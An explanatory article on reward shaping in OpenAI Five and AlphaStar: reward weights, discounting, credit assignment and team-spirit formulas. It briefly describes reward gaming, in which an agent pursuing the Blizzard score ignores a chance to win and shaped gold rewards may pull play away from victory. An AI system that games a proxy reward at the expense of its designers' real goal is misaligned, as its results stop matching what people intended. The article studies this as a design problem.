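# Shaped reward in StarCraft II and Dota 2 agents: what it bought and what it biased

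## What did the two agents have to learn, and from what reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designers of a task usually care about one outcome, such as winning a game, and could reward that alone. Reward shaping means adding rewards along the way to guide the program towards that outcome. These extra rewards can make learning much faster, but they can also teach the program to collect them even when doing so makes the outcome less likely.

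Two of the best-known game-playing programs of 2019 learned from shaped rewards. OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II. Both games involve thousands of decisions, but only winning counts in the end. OpenAI added rewards for gains inside the game, such as gold and destroyed buildings, while DeepMind added rewards for resembling strategies from human games.

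### The two games

In Dota 2, two teams of five play on a square map with their bases in opposite corners. Each base contains a building called the ancient, and a team wins by destroying the other team's ancient. Every player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. The bases are connected by three paths called lanes. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps walk along the lanes in a steady stream and attack any enemy in the way. Killing creeps and enemy heroes brings gold, which buys items, and experience, which raises a hero's level and strengthens its abilities. Towers guard the lanes, and a team normally has to destroy several to reach the enemy ancient. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Having more gold helps a team fight, but the team with more gold can still lose.

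Competitive StarCraft II is usually a game for two players. Each picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings, and starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and gas, which the player uses to produce more workers, buildings and eventually an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. The build order is the sequence in which a player makes the first units and buildings. It largely determines the strategy, because resources spent on an early attack cannot also go into a bigger economy. No army beats all the others. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of the finished system, compares the units to rock, paper and scissors. A good player therefore needs to master many strategies.

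### One attack on a tower

In April 2019, OpenAI Five played OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how two of OpenAI Five's heroes, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden, began to attack a tower during the first game. OG's heroes chased them off, but half a minute later OpenAI Five's creeps brought the tower down anyway. This episode is enough to explain the field's basic terms.

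The *state* is the complete situation in the game at one instant, including every unit's position and health and each hero's gold. OpenAI Five never saw the full state, because the game hides enemies who are out of sight. It received an observation of about 16,000 numbers instead. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as hitting a tower or stepping away from it. OpenAI Five chose an action for each hero on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. The *policy* is the rule that turns everything the agent has observed so far into a probability for each available action. OpenAI Five's policy was a neural network with about 159 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a separate copy of the network controlled each of the five heroes.

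After each step of a training game the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. An attack like the one above earned OpenAI Five a little reward as the tower lost health, and cost it some whenever its own heroes lost theirs. What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from a given moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

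Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number no greater than 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. OpenAI (2018) gradually raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 while training an early version of the agent. Half a minute of Dota 2 is 225 steps, and a reward that far away keeps about 64 per cent of its weight when γ is 0.998 and about 93 per cent when it is 0.9997.

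Nobody knows the return in advance, so the learning algorithm works with expected returns. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the standard definitions. The *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy π. The quantity $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows π. The *advantage* of the action is the difference, $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$.

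For example, suppose that when the human heroes come into view, the policy retreats with probability ¾ and keeps hitting the tower with probability ¼. The expected return is 4 after a retreat and 0 after staying, because both heroes will probably die if they stay. The value of the state is then ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 0 = 3, so retreating has an advantage of 4 − 3 = +1 and staying has an advantage of 0 − 3 = −3. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, so the heroes will retreat a little more often in similar situations. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both learned by actor-critic methods like this, in which the program learns an estimate of the value function alongside the policy.

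The 4 and the 0 are both sums of rewards. If the designers had set a high enough reward for damaging towers, staying to die would have had the higher total, and training would have taught the heroes to stay, whether or not that helped them win.

### Winning and what stands in for it

The most direct reward for a game is a *terminal reward*, which is given only when the game ends. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game as a research environment, defines a terminal reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. A terminal reward is the extreme case of a *sparse reward*, which is zero at almost every step, whereas a *dense reward* is non-zero at many or most steps.

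The same paper offers a much denser alternative, the Blizzard score. Human players see this score only at the end of a game, but a program can read it at every step and use each change as a reward. The score rises as a player mines resources and falls as the player loses units or buildings, according to *Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic Agent for Starcraft II* (2018). *StarCraft II* treats the win-or-loss reward as the one that really matters, and says the score correlates with winning only "to some extent".

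In the experiments of *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018), score and win rate sometimes failed to rise together, especially against weak opponents. An agent pursuing a higher score could miss its best chance to win by ignoring an opening to attack the enemy base.

The score in that experiment was a *proxy objective*, the quantity that training maximises in place of the one the designers want, which in these games is the probability of winning. Passing up the decisive attack was *reward gaming*, behaviour that raises the proxy objective but leaves the chance of winning the same or lower. This takes no cunning, since the agent was doing what its reward had trained it to do.

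A *shaped reward* is the terminal reward plus extra signals meant to guide learning towards it. *Shaping Proto-Value Functions via Rewards* (2015) similarly describes shaping as adding rewards for right behaviour to those the environment provides. A reward can be dense without being shaped. The Blizzard score, used alone, is dense, but it replaces the reward for winning instead of adding to it. A shaped reward can also be sparse, if the designer adds only a handful of bonuses over a whole game.

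### The two systems

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five in a single run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. The agent started with random parameters and learned by *self-play*, playing four games out of five against its current version and the rest against past versions. In August 2018 it lost both its games at The International, the annual Dota 2 world championship. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the winner of that championship, by two games to none. OpenAI reported that by then it had played about 45,000 years' worth of Dota 2 against itself.

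From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4 per cent. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of those games, some before play had properly begun, and Berner and colleagues counted them all as wins for OpenAI Five. Without the abandoned games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, still about 99 per cent. The game was slightly simplified. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, its matches excluded items that let a player control several units at once, and hand-written scripts bought its items.

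In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report that they first trained AlphaStar's networks to predict the actions of human players in 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone produced agents that ranked above 84 per cent of human players. They then trained the agents with reinforcement learning for 44 days, using an extended form of self-play with a league of current and past agents, some of which were trained only to expose weaknesses in the others.

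A preliminary version played two leading professionals in January 2019. The finished agents, one for each race, played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official online service. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reported that the games took place on the service's European servers that summer. All three agents reached Grandmaster, the highest league, and were rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. This figure is not comparable to OpenAI Five's 99.4 per cent, which is the share of games it won.

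Both teams tracked progress during training with ratings computed from match results. OpenAI used TrueSkill, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a gap of about 8.3 points means that the stronger agent wins 80 per cent of the time. DeepMind used Elo, the chess rating system, and in its experiments on AlphaStar's components it gave a rating of 0 to a bot that never acts. A team can use such ratings to measure the effect of an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component to find out what it contributed. Ablations are better evidence about reward than the famous matches against people. The two projects differed in the game, the starting point, the opponents and the use of human data, so those matches cannot show which reward worked better, or how much either one helped.

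Berner and colleagues wanted to maximise the probability of beating professional players, but in practice they maximised a proxy, a reward with additional signals for events such as deaths and resource collection. They chose these signals once, near the start of the project, based on the team's knowledge of Dota 2, and made only minor changes afterwards.

AlphaStar received a reward only at the end of the game, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount (γ = 1). A discount would have made an early win worth more than a late one. With this reward alone, the value of a state is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, which is as close to the true objective as a reward can come. Vinyals and colleagues also added *pseudo-rewards*, extra rewards for matching a build order or a set of units from a human game.

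Vinyals and colleagues fairly describe OpenAI Five's rewards as "handcrafted", but their own additions to the reward were also a design choice, though human players supplied the content. The two designs are therefore likely to cause different errors. A Dota 2 agent trained by OpenAI's method can be rewarded for gold and kills that bring it no closer to destroying the enemy's ancient, while DeepMind's agent may stick to a human opening when its opponent calls for a different one.

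## Why is winning alone a hard signal to learn from?

An agent rewarded only at the end of a game has to work out which of its earlier actions caused the result. This problem, called *credit assignment*, is hard in long games for three reasons. Most decisions come long before the result (delay). The result depends on thousands of decisions, so it is weak evidence about any one of them (variance). And the agent may never try the plans that would win, in which case no reward can reinforce them (exploration). OpenAI and DeepMind used extra reward, among other tools, to address these difficulties.

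### Delay

A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, which Berner and colleagues count as roughly 20,000 steps for OpenAI Five. How much the result matters at the start of the game depends on the discount factor γ. Values such as 0.9993 are hard to interpret, so OpenAI converts them into a *horizon*, measured in seconds of game time:

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $T$ is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. With a horizon of $H$ seconds, a reward $t$ seconds away has a weight of about $e^{-t/H}$, which is about 37 per cent when $t = H$. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win at the end of a 45-minute game (2,700 seconds) has a weight at the first step of $e^{-2700/180}$, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The table gives the weights calculated in the same way for other horizons that OpenAI used.

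| Horizon | γ | Weight of the result at the first step | Where OpenAI used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | Start of OpenAI Five's training |
| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | Smaller experiments |
| 360 seconds | 0.9996 | 0.0006 | End of Rerun, a second full training run |
| 840 seconds | 0.9998 | 0.04 | End of OpenAI Five's training |
| 1 hour | 0.99996 | 0.47 | A small run trained on wins and losses alone |

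A bigger reward for winning would not solve the problem, because it would increase the result's weight by the same factor at every step of the game. With a 180-second horizon, the result weighs about three million times as much at the last step as at the first. Ten minutes before the end, it has 4 per cent of its full weight. A designer can instead add earlier rewards or lengthen the horizon, and OpenAI did both.

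Many researchers doubted that agents could learn over horizons of several minutes. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that its team had expected this to require new methods such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one policy sets intermediate goals and another learns to reach them. The 2018 version of OpenAI Five ended training with a reward half-life of five minutes, meaning that a reward five minutes away counted half as much as an immediate one. The longest half-life was half a second in the paper that introduced PPO, the learning algorithm behind OpenAI Five, and 4.4 seconds in the paper on Rainbow, an agent for Atari games.

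Berner and colleagues later tested the effect of the horizon by taking an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continuing its training with horizons of 45, 90, 180, 360 and 720 seconds. They then measured how often each version beat the original agent. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, up to the longest they tried, but with diminishing returns.

Berner and colleagues conclude that their algorithm could assign credit for rewards 6 to 12 minutes ahead. They started from a skilled agent because they did not expect a beginner to plan that far, so the experiment does not show that long horizons help from the start of training. All versions kept the shaped reward, so a longer horizon gave more weight to later gold and towers as well as to winning.

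OpenAI Five's horizon grew from 60 to 840 seconds during training, but the last part of that increase may have mattered little. In May 2019 OpenAI began training Rerun from random parameters, using the final version of the game and code. Rerun's horizon rose only from 180 to 360 seconds, yet after two months it won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues therefore list the increase from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that turned out to be unimportant. They still expected Rerun to improve further, partly because its horizon had not reached the final setting.

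OpenAI Five's success does not show that scale alone can overcome the delay of a reward given only at the end of the game, because OpenAI Five never had to rely on a reward 20,000 steps away. In 2019 OpenAI wrote that scale was the fundamental improvement the problem had needed, which may be a fair account of what OpenAI changed.

### Variance

AlphaStar did not discount its reward, so the result of a game counted as much for early actions as for late ones. This also made the returns noisier, because the return for each action depended on everything that happened afterward in the game, including the opponent's choices and the agent's own later mistakes.

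A Dota 2 team of five heroes makes about 100,000 decisions in a 45-minute game. If the only reward is for winning, the simplest learning algorithms make every action in a won game more likely, including blunders, and give a hero who did nothing useful as much credit as the one who won the decisive fight. These errors average out over many games, but slowly. Suppose that one early choice raises the chance of winning from 50 to 51 per cent. Detecting that difference from results alone, at the usual threshold of two standard errors, would take about 20,000 games with the choice and 20,000 without it. OpenAI Five's largest batches, the data used for a single update, held about 3 million steps, equivalent to about 150 games.

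The value function removes much of this noise. The algorithm compares what happened with what it expected, so a win from a position that was already 95 per cent won gives the last few actions little credit. It can also judge an action long before the game ends, from the change in the estimate immediately afterwards:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

With a terminal reward, $\delta_t$ is little more than the change in the expected result until the last step.

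OpenAI Five's first game against OG shows how much an agent's predicted chance of winning can change during a game. Berner and colleagues had trained an extra output of the network to predict the probability of winning. The prediction dropped about five minutes into the game, when OG killed several of OpenAI Five's heroes. It reached 95 per cent at about 18 minutes, after OpenAI Five had killed three of OG's heroes in a row. If an agent's value function follows the game this closely, the agent gets useful feedback within seconds, even when its only reward comes at the end.

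But while the agent's value estimates are still wrong, they give credit to the wrong actions. OpenAI Five used *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), a compromise between relying on actual rewards and relying on estimates. GAE adds up the changes over the following steps, with weights that shrink by a factor λ as well as γ:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

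If λ is 1, the intermediate estimates cancel out, leaving the actual return minus the first estimate, which is right on average but noisy. If λ is 0, the calculation looks only one step ahead, which reduces the noise but keeps every error in the value function.

OpenAI set λ to 0.95. With this setting, a reward 20 steps (2.7 seconds) after an action has 36 per cent of the weight it would have if λ were 1, and a reward 30 seconds after has about 0.001 per cent. Only the actions of the last few seconds therefore get direct credit for a victory, and earlier actions can get credit only through the value function.

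### Learning from fragments of games

The length of the games forced OpenAI to rely on the value function in another way. A training game could take up to two hours, and early in the project, OpenAI's machines played each game to the end before sending the data for training. By then the network had gone through thousands of updates, and Berner and colleagues found that learning from such old data was "often useless or destructive". They switched to sending segments of 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play. In a smaller experiment, even a lag of a few minutes, or about eight versions of the network, slowed learning significantly.

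A 45-minute game produces about 79 of these segments, and only the last one contains the result. In the other 78, an agent rewarded only for the result would receive zero reward, and the algorithm has to use the value estimate at the end of each segment in place of the rest of the game. This estimate is arbitrary at the start of training, so those 78 segments contain no information about winning. The estimate first becomes accurate near the end of the game, where the data include the result. It can then improve for earlier segments, one after another, back to the opening. A dense reward provides feedback in almost every segment from the start of training.

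The win predictions from the OG game show that this backward spread can work. Berner and colleagues trained them on segments of the same length. The target for a game's last segment was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the target for every earlier segment was the network's own prediction at that segment's end. The predictions became reasonably accurate, and even an early, weak version of Rerun could partly distinguish situations that lead to a win. But learning to play from the result alone is harder than learning to predict it, and the network that made these predictions had learned to play from shaped reward.

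AlphaStar also depended heavily on its value function. During training, Vinyals and colleagues gave this function the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own, which made its estimates less noisy because it did not have to infer what the opponent was hiding. The policy did not receive this information. In an ablation on one map, with Protoss against Protoss, agents trained this way won 82 per cent of their games against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22 per cent for agents whose value function received only their own side's observations. The value function is not used after training, so the whole difference came from how well the agents had learned.

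### Exploration

Even a perfect value function can only evaluate what the agent actually does, and both games offer far more options than any agent can try. An OpenAI Five hero picks a primary action, such as attacking or casting a spell, then one of 189 units as a target, one of 81 positions around a unit, and one of four frames on which to act. With at most 30 primary actions, there are up to 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations, though most are unavailable at any given moment. In OpenAI Five's two games against OG, Berner and colleagues found an average of 8,000 to 80,000 available actions, depending on the hero. A typical position has about 35 legal moves in chess and about 250 in Go.

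AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ choices at each step. It chooses one of several hundred types of action, a target, which of its units will carry out the order, and when to make its next decision. The choice of units accounts for much of the total, since an army of 50 has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible subsets.

These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because many of the options are nearly equivalent. It usually makes no difference whether the agent sends an army to a point or slightly to the left of it. Long plans are a more serious obstacle. If a plan takes 20 steps and the agent has a one-in-ten chance of choosing a suitable action at each step, it will complete the plan by accident once in 10²⁰ attempts on average.

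Vinyals and colleagues give an example from StarCraft II. An agent that has learned to build ground units and fight well with them might become stronger by adding air units, but only if it produces them and then handles them skilfully, which takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. Its first air units will fight badly and use up resources that could have gone to the ground army. The agent therefore loses more often and, with a terminal reward, it learns to stop building air units. Random deviation is unlikely to produce the whole plan, and training discourages partial attempts. DeepMind addressed this by using human games, in which players had already worked out such plans.

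OpenAI met the same problem with Roshan, a powerful neutral monster in Dota 2. Early in training, its agents were too weak to kill Roshan, and by the time they were strong enough, they had learned never to go near it. As one remedy, OpenAI randomized Roshan's health in training games, from zero to the full amount, so that even weak agents sometimes won the fight.

Buyback, which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero at once, caused similar trouble. A script handled it until OpenAI gave control to the network, which at first made worse decisions than the script. Agents then adapted their whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback, and their skill fell. OpenAI avoided this by letting the network control buyback in a small share of games and slowly raising that share.

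Making the agent act more randomly does not solve the problem. OpenAI used an entropy bonus, an extra term in training that favours more varied choices. OpenAI's usual setting worked best in early training. With a smaller bonus the agent explored too little, and with a larger one it did much worse because its actions were too random. Rewarding the first steps of a useful plan can help more, but only if the designer knows which steps those are.

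### Large action spaces and older data

A large action space also makes it harder to learn from games that an earlier version of the agent played. AlphaStar learned from stored games, using each piece of data twice, and its policy had often changed since those games were played. The usual correction weights each action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. These ratios multiply over a series of steps. If the current policy is 5 per cent less likely to choose each of 100 actions, the product is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so what happened after those actions has little effect on learning. AlphaStar's correction method, V-trace, also caps each ratio at 1, so actions that have become more likely cannot offset those that have become less likely.

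With so many options, two policies are very unlikely to choose the same actions over many steps, even if they play in much the same way. If the old policy sent the army to one square and the current policy would send it to the adjacent one, the correction gives the old game much less weight, although the result would probably have been the same. This problem is worst for a reward at the end of the game, which may be thousands of steps away.

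Vinyals and colleagues dealt with this by changing the learning algorithm. They kept V-trace for the policy but treated the type of action, its timing and its other details as separate choices. For the value function they used TD(λ) without V-trace's correction. TD(λ) blends actual and estimated returns, much as GAE does. They also added an "upgoing" update, which follows the actual course of a game as long as the agent's actions turn out at least as well as expected, and uses the value estimate once an action turns out worse. With V-trace alone, agents won 49 per cent of their games against the fixed opponents. TD(λ) raised this to 73 per cent, and the upgoing update to 82 per cent.

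### Why chess and Go were easier

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, reached superhuman strength with a reward only for the result, but its games are much shorter than games of Dota 2. Berner and colleagues put a typical game of chess at 80 moves and one of Go at 150. With a discount factor γ of 0.9993, the result of a 150-move game would still have about 90 per cent of its weight at the first move. AlphaStar acted about once every 0.37 seconds, so a ten-minute game of StarCraft II involved some 1,600 decisions, about a twelfth of the number in a game of Dota 2.

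AlphaZero also searched before each move, using the rules of the game and its network's estimates to look ahead through possible continuations. The move it found was usually better than the network's first choice, and training moved the network towards it. AlphaZero therefore had something to learn from at every move, and the search could find a good sequence of moves that the network would not yet have played by itself. The original AlphaGo used search too, but it began by imitating human games, as AlphaStar later did.

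Search requires predicting what will follow each possible move. The rules and the visible board are enough for this in chess, but in StarCraft II and Dota 2 much of the enemy's activity is hidden, and a program would have to model it before it could look ahead. Vinyals and colleagues cite such imperfect models as a difficulty for search, and AlphaStar learned without search. OpenAI Five also did not search during play, and it got its step-by-step feedback from the reward.

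## How was OpenAI Five's reward built?

OpenAI Five earned reward at almost every step of a training game, mostly for things that Dota 2 players agree are good, such as collecting gold or damaging enemy buildings. Berner and colleagues list 21 signals, including winning. At each step, the program multiplied every signal by a fixed weight and summed the results for each hero. It then adjusted each sum for the enemy team's gains, the elapsed game time and the gains of the hero's teammates.

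OpenAI based these signals loosely on potential-based shaping, a form of extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged under certain conditions. OpenAI Five's reward did not meet those conditions.

### The weights

Individual signals went only to the hero concerned, while all five heroes received the full amount of each team signal, wherever they were on the map.

| Group | Signal | Weight | How it worked |
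|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Gold gained | 0.006 | Per unit of gold |
| Individual | Gold spent | 0.0006 | Per unit spent on items without using the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop |
| Individual | Experience gained | 0.002 | Per unit of experience |
| Individual | Health changed | 2 | Fraction of the hero's maximum health, on a curve |
| Individual | Mana changed | 0.75 | Fraction of the hero's maximum mana, the energy that spells use up |
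| Individual | Last hit | −0.16 | For striking the blow that kills an enemy creep |
| Individual | Deny | 0.15 | For killing a creep on the hero's own side before the enemy can |
| Individual | Killed hero | −0.6 | For killing an enemy hero |
| Individual | Hero death | −1 | For dying |
| Individual | Lane assignment | −0.15 | Per second in the wrong lane |
| Team | First-tier tower | 2.25 | Outermost towers |
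| Team | Second-tier tower | 3 | Next towers along each lane |
| Team | Third-tier tower | 4.5 | Towers guarding the barracks |
| Team | Fourth-tier tower | 2.25 | Towers next to the ancient |
| Team | Shrine | 2.25 | A building that heals heroes |
| Team | Barracks | 6 | Buildings whose loss strengthens the enemy's creeps |
| Team | Megas unlocked | 4 | For destroying the last enemy barracks, which makes the team's creeps far stronger |
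| Team | Gained Aegis | 5 | For taking the item that Roshan drops, which revives its holder once |
| Team | Courier death | −2 | For losing the courier |
| Team | Ancient's health | 5 | Fraction of the ancient's maximum health |
| Win | Win | 5 | For winning the game |

Only the ratios between these weights matter much. During training, OpenAI divided the rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, so doubling every weight would have made little difference once the estimate adjusted.

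Heroes were rewarded for earning gold, and they kept that reward even after spending the gold or losing it by dying. They also received a much smaller reward for spending gold, but only when they shopped in person instead of using the courier.

Killing an enemy hero had a negative weight because the kill already earned plenty of reward through gold and experience. If a kill brought 300 gold and 250 experience (the real amounts vary), the hero would earn 1.8 for the gold and 0.5 for the experience, and the −0.6 would reduce the total from 2.3 to 1.7. Without that correction, the kill would have earned slightly more than a first-tier tower. The correction for last hits worked in the same way. Berner and colleagues put the total for killing a creep at about 0.4 after subtracting 0.16, which implies about 0.56 from gold and experience.

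The health signal followed a curve, so that health mattered more when a hero had little left. At a fraction $x$ of full health, the hero's health had the value

$$h(x) = \frac{x + 1 - (1-x)^4}{2}$$

which the program multiplied by the weight of 2. Losing the first tenth of its health cost a hero 0.10, while losing the last tenth cost 0.44. A hero that went from full health to death lost 2 in this way and another 1 for dying. Healing earned back what damage had cost, apart from the effect of the game clock, so a hero could not profit by getting hurt and recovering over and over. OpenAI set this curve once and never tuned it.

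The reward for mana worked in a similar way but was linear. A hero lost some reward when it cast a spell and regained it as its mana recovered. A spell therefore had to bring some other benefit to be worth casting, although the penalty for using a hero's entire supply was only 0.75.

For towers, shrines and barracks, the agents received two-thirds of the reward gradually as the building lost health and one-third when it was destroyed. A first-tier tower was therefore worth 1.5 for damage and 0.75 for destruction. When creeps finished off a tower in a training game, as they did in the match against OG, the whole team received the rest of the reward.

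OpenAI reported in June 2018 that its agents gave up gold from creeps to group together and attack towers, much as professionals do. OpenAI took this as evidence that the agents were planning over a long horizon. But every hero also received a direct reward for each tower, so the reward weights may explain part of this behaviour.

Unlike the other signals, the lane penalty was meant to make the agent try different lane arrangements. In training games, OpenAI assigned each hero to a random set of lanes and penalised it for leaving them. About 33 seconds in the wrong lane at the start of a game took as much reward from a hero as a win would give it, before any sharing with teammates. The penalty applied only until a randomly chosen time in the game, and OpenAI did not use it in matches against people.

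### Subtracting the enemy's reward

In most training games, the same network controlled both teams. If both could earn reward by leaving each other alone and killing creeps, training might teach them to do that. To rule this out, OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from the reward of each hero:

$$r_i = \rho_i - \bar{\rho}_{\text{enemy}}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the hero's own weighted sum and $\bar{\rho}_{\text{enemy}}$ is the average of the five enemy heroes' sums. The rewards of all ten heroes then add up to zero. For example, Dota 2 slowly gives every hero gold, but this income cancels out because both teams receive it. The same subtraction applies to the reward for winning, so each winner gets 5 and each loser gets −5.

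The subtraction also rewards defence. When a team saves a tower, it avoids a loss equal to the reward the attackers would have earned. Stopping an enemy hero from earning 100 gold, worth 0.6, raises each defending hero's reward by 0.12, because the formula subtracts the average reward of the five enemies.

The subtraction removes only the gains that both teams make. A growing lead in gold still earns reward, whether or not the team uses it to attack.

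### Adjusting for the game clock

Heroes become much more powerful as a game goes on. A hero who struggles to kill one weak creep in the opening may kill several with a single stroke near the end. The late game therefore produces more reward, positive and negative, and Berner and colleagues explain that learning would otherwise have concentrated on it and ignored the opening. They multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

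$$0.6^{m/10}$$

where $m$ is the number of minutes since the game began. This factor falls by 40 per cent every ten minutes. Suppose that a first-tier tower loses all its health in one attack at minute 20. Each hero on the attacking team receives 2.25 × 0.36 = 0.81, and each defender receives −0.81.

The reward for winning was exempt, so the other rewards lost value relative to it as the game went on. The last column of the table shows how much gold each hero must earn at that moment to receive the same reward as for a win.

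| Minute | Multiplier | First-tier tower | Barracks | Gold per hero equal to a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.25 | 6.00 | 833 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.35 | 3.60 | 1,389 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 2.16 | 2,315 |
| 30 | 0.216 | 0.49 | 1.30 | 3,858 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 6,430 |

Unlike the discount factor γ, the multiplier depends only on the game clock, but both make later gold worth less than gold now. The multiplier shrinks at the same rate as a discount with a horizon of about 1,175 seconds. Combined with OpenAI Five's final horizon of 840 seconds, it gives an effective horizon of about 490 seconds for every reward except the win. The agent therefore had an incentive to take gold and towers early, beyond their usefulness, but its horizon for winning remained 840 seconds.

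### Sharing reward within the team

Having five heroes on a team creates another credit-assignment problem. If all five receive the reward when one kills a creep, training also reinforces whatever the other four were doing, but if only the killer receives it, the heroes may compete with each other. Early in the project, OpenAI's bots stole kills from their teammates.

OpenAI controlled this trade-off with a setting called *team spirit*, written τ, which runs from 0 to 1:

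$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}$$

Here $\bar{\rho}$ is the average reward of the hero's team. Each hero receives only its individual reward when τ is 0 and only the team's average when τ is 1.

If one hero earns an individual reward ρ and its teammates earn nothing, the average is ρ/5. With τ at 0.3, the hero receives 0.7ρ + 0.3 × ρ/5 = 0.76ρ, and each teammate receives 0.06ρ. With τ at 1, all five receive 0.2ρ. The total is ρ in both cases.

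Raising τ does not change team rewards, because all five heroes already receive the same amount, but it makes a hero's own creep kills less valuable relative to towers. If a last hit is worth 0.4, a first-tier tower gives a hero as much reward as about 7 of its own last hits when τ is 0.3 and about 28 when τ is 1.

OpenAI Five's team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1.0 during training. The final value matches OpenAI's goal of having every hero act for the team. A low value gave each hero clearer feedback about its own fighting, but in small experiments it helped only early in training. In Rerun, the second full training run, OpenAI began raising team spirit from 0.3 around day 13 and stopped at 0.8, because Rerun caught up with OpenAI Five before the planned increase to 1.0.

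OpenAI also tried choosing team spirit at random from four values in each game and telling the agent which one applied. The researchers hoped the agent would explore both selfish and selfless play, but soon decided the randomisation was not helping and turned it off.

The three adjustments fit into one formula. For everything except the win, a hero's reward is

$$r_i = 0.6^{m/10}\left[(1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho} - \bar{\rho}_{\text{enemy}}\right]$$

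The program can share reward within a team before or after subtracting the enemy's average and get the same result, because sharing does not change either team's average. For the kill worth 1.7 in the earlier example, at minute 10 and with τ at 0.3, the killer receives about 0.78, each teammate about 0.06 and each enemy about −0.20. These figures exclude the victim's penalty for dying and any health it lost.

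### How large was the reward for winning?

Some illustrative arithmetic shows how much reward could come from gold alone. Suppose that each hero on a team earns 15,000 gold at a steady rate over 40 minutes. Before the clock adjustment, this is worth 90 to each hero. The adjustment reduces the average value of the gold to about 43 per cent of its starting value:

$$15{,}000 \times 0.006 \times \frac{1}{40}\int_0^{40} 0.6^{m/10}\,dm \approx 38$$

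A win is worth 5. The 38 for gold overstates gold's influence, however, because the enemy team earns gold too. If each hero's lead over the enemy average grows steadily to 5,000 gold, subtracting the enemy's average gold reward leaves about 13. That is still more than the difference of 10 between winning and losing, and it doesn't count experience, buildings or anything else.

Even this comparison does not measure how far the reward pulled play away from winning, because training responds to differences between actions, and an action that builds a gold lead often improves the chance of winning too. The two goals conflict when a team has to choose between them, for example when it can either collect more gold or end the game.

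The balance also shifts toward winning as the game goes on. With a horizon of 840 seconds, the reward of 5 for a win at minute 40 is worth only about 0.3 at the start, while the same growing gold lead is worth about 6, so the agent's incentives in the opening of this example come almost entirely from the extra signals. At minute 30, the win is worth about 2.4, and what the team will add to its gold lead in the last ten minutes is worth about 0.9.

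Some objectives carried a larger reward or penalty than their importance in the game suggests. Before the clock adjustment, taking the Aegis gave each hero as much reward as winning the game, and destroying a barracks gave more. Losing the courier subtracted 2 from every hero's reward, twice the direct penalty for a hero's own death.

### The weights of 2018 and 2019

OpenAI published an earlier list of weights in June 2018, when it announced that OpenAI Five had begun to beat amateur teams. Many of the weights are the same as in the December 2019 paper, including those for gold gained, experience, health, mana, kills and deaths. The main differences are below.

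| Part of the reward | June 2018 | December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Last hit | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Deny | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Lane assignment | −0.02 | −0.15 per second |
| Gold spent | Not listed | 0.0006 |
| Courier death | Not listed | −2 |
| Gained Aegis | Not listed | 5 |
| Clock adjustment | All rewards | All except the win |
| Team spirit | 0.2 to 0.97 | 0.3 to 1.0 |

The last-hit reward is positive in OpenAI's 2018 list and negative in the 2019 list from Berner and colleagues. Neither sign is an obvious misprint, because the notes in each list match its number. OpenAI described the reward as an addition to the gold and experience from the creep, while Berner and colleagues described it as a reduction. Neither document mentions a change.

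The two versions differ by 0.32 per creep, which is enough to matter to anyone who wants to reproduce the reward. For a hero who kills 200 creeps at a steady rate over 40 minutes, the difference adds up to about 27 after the clock adjustment, although much of it would cancel if the enemy heroes killed similar numbers.

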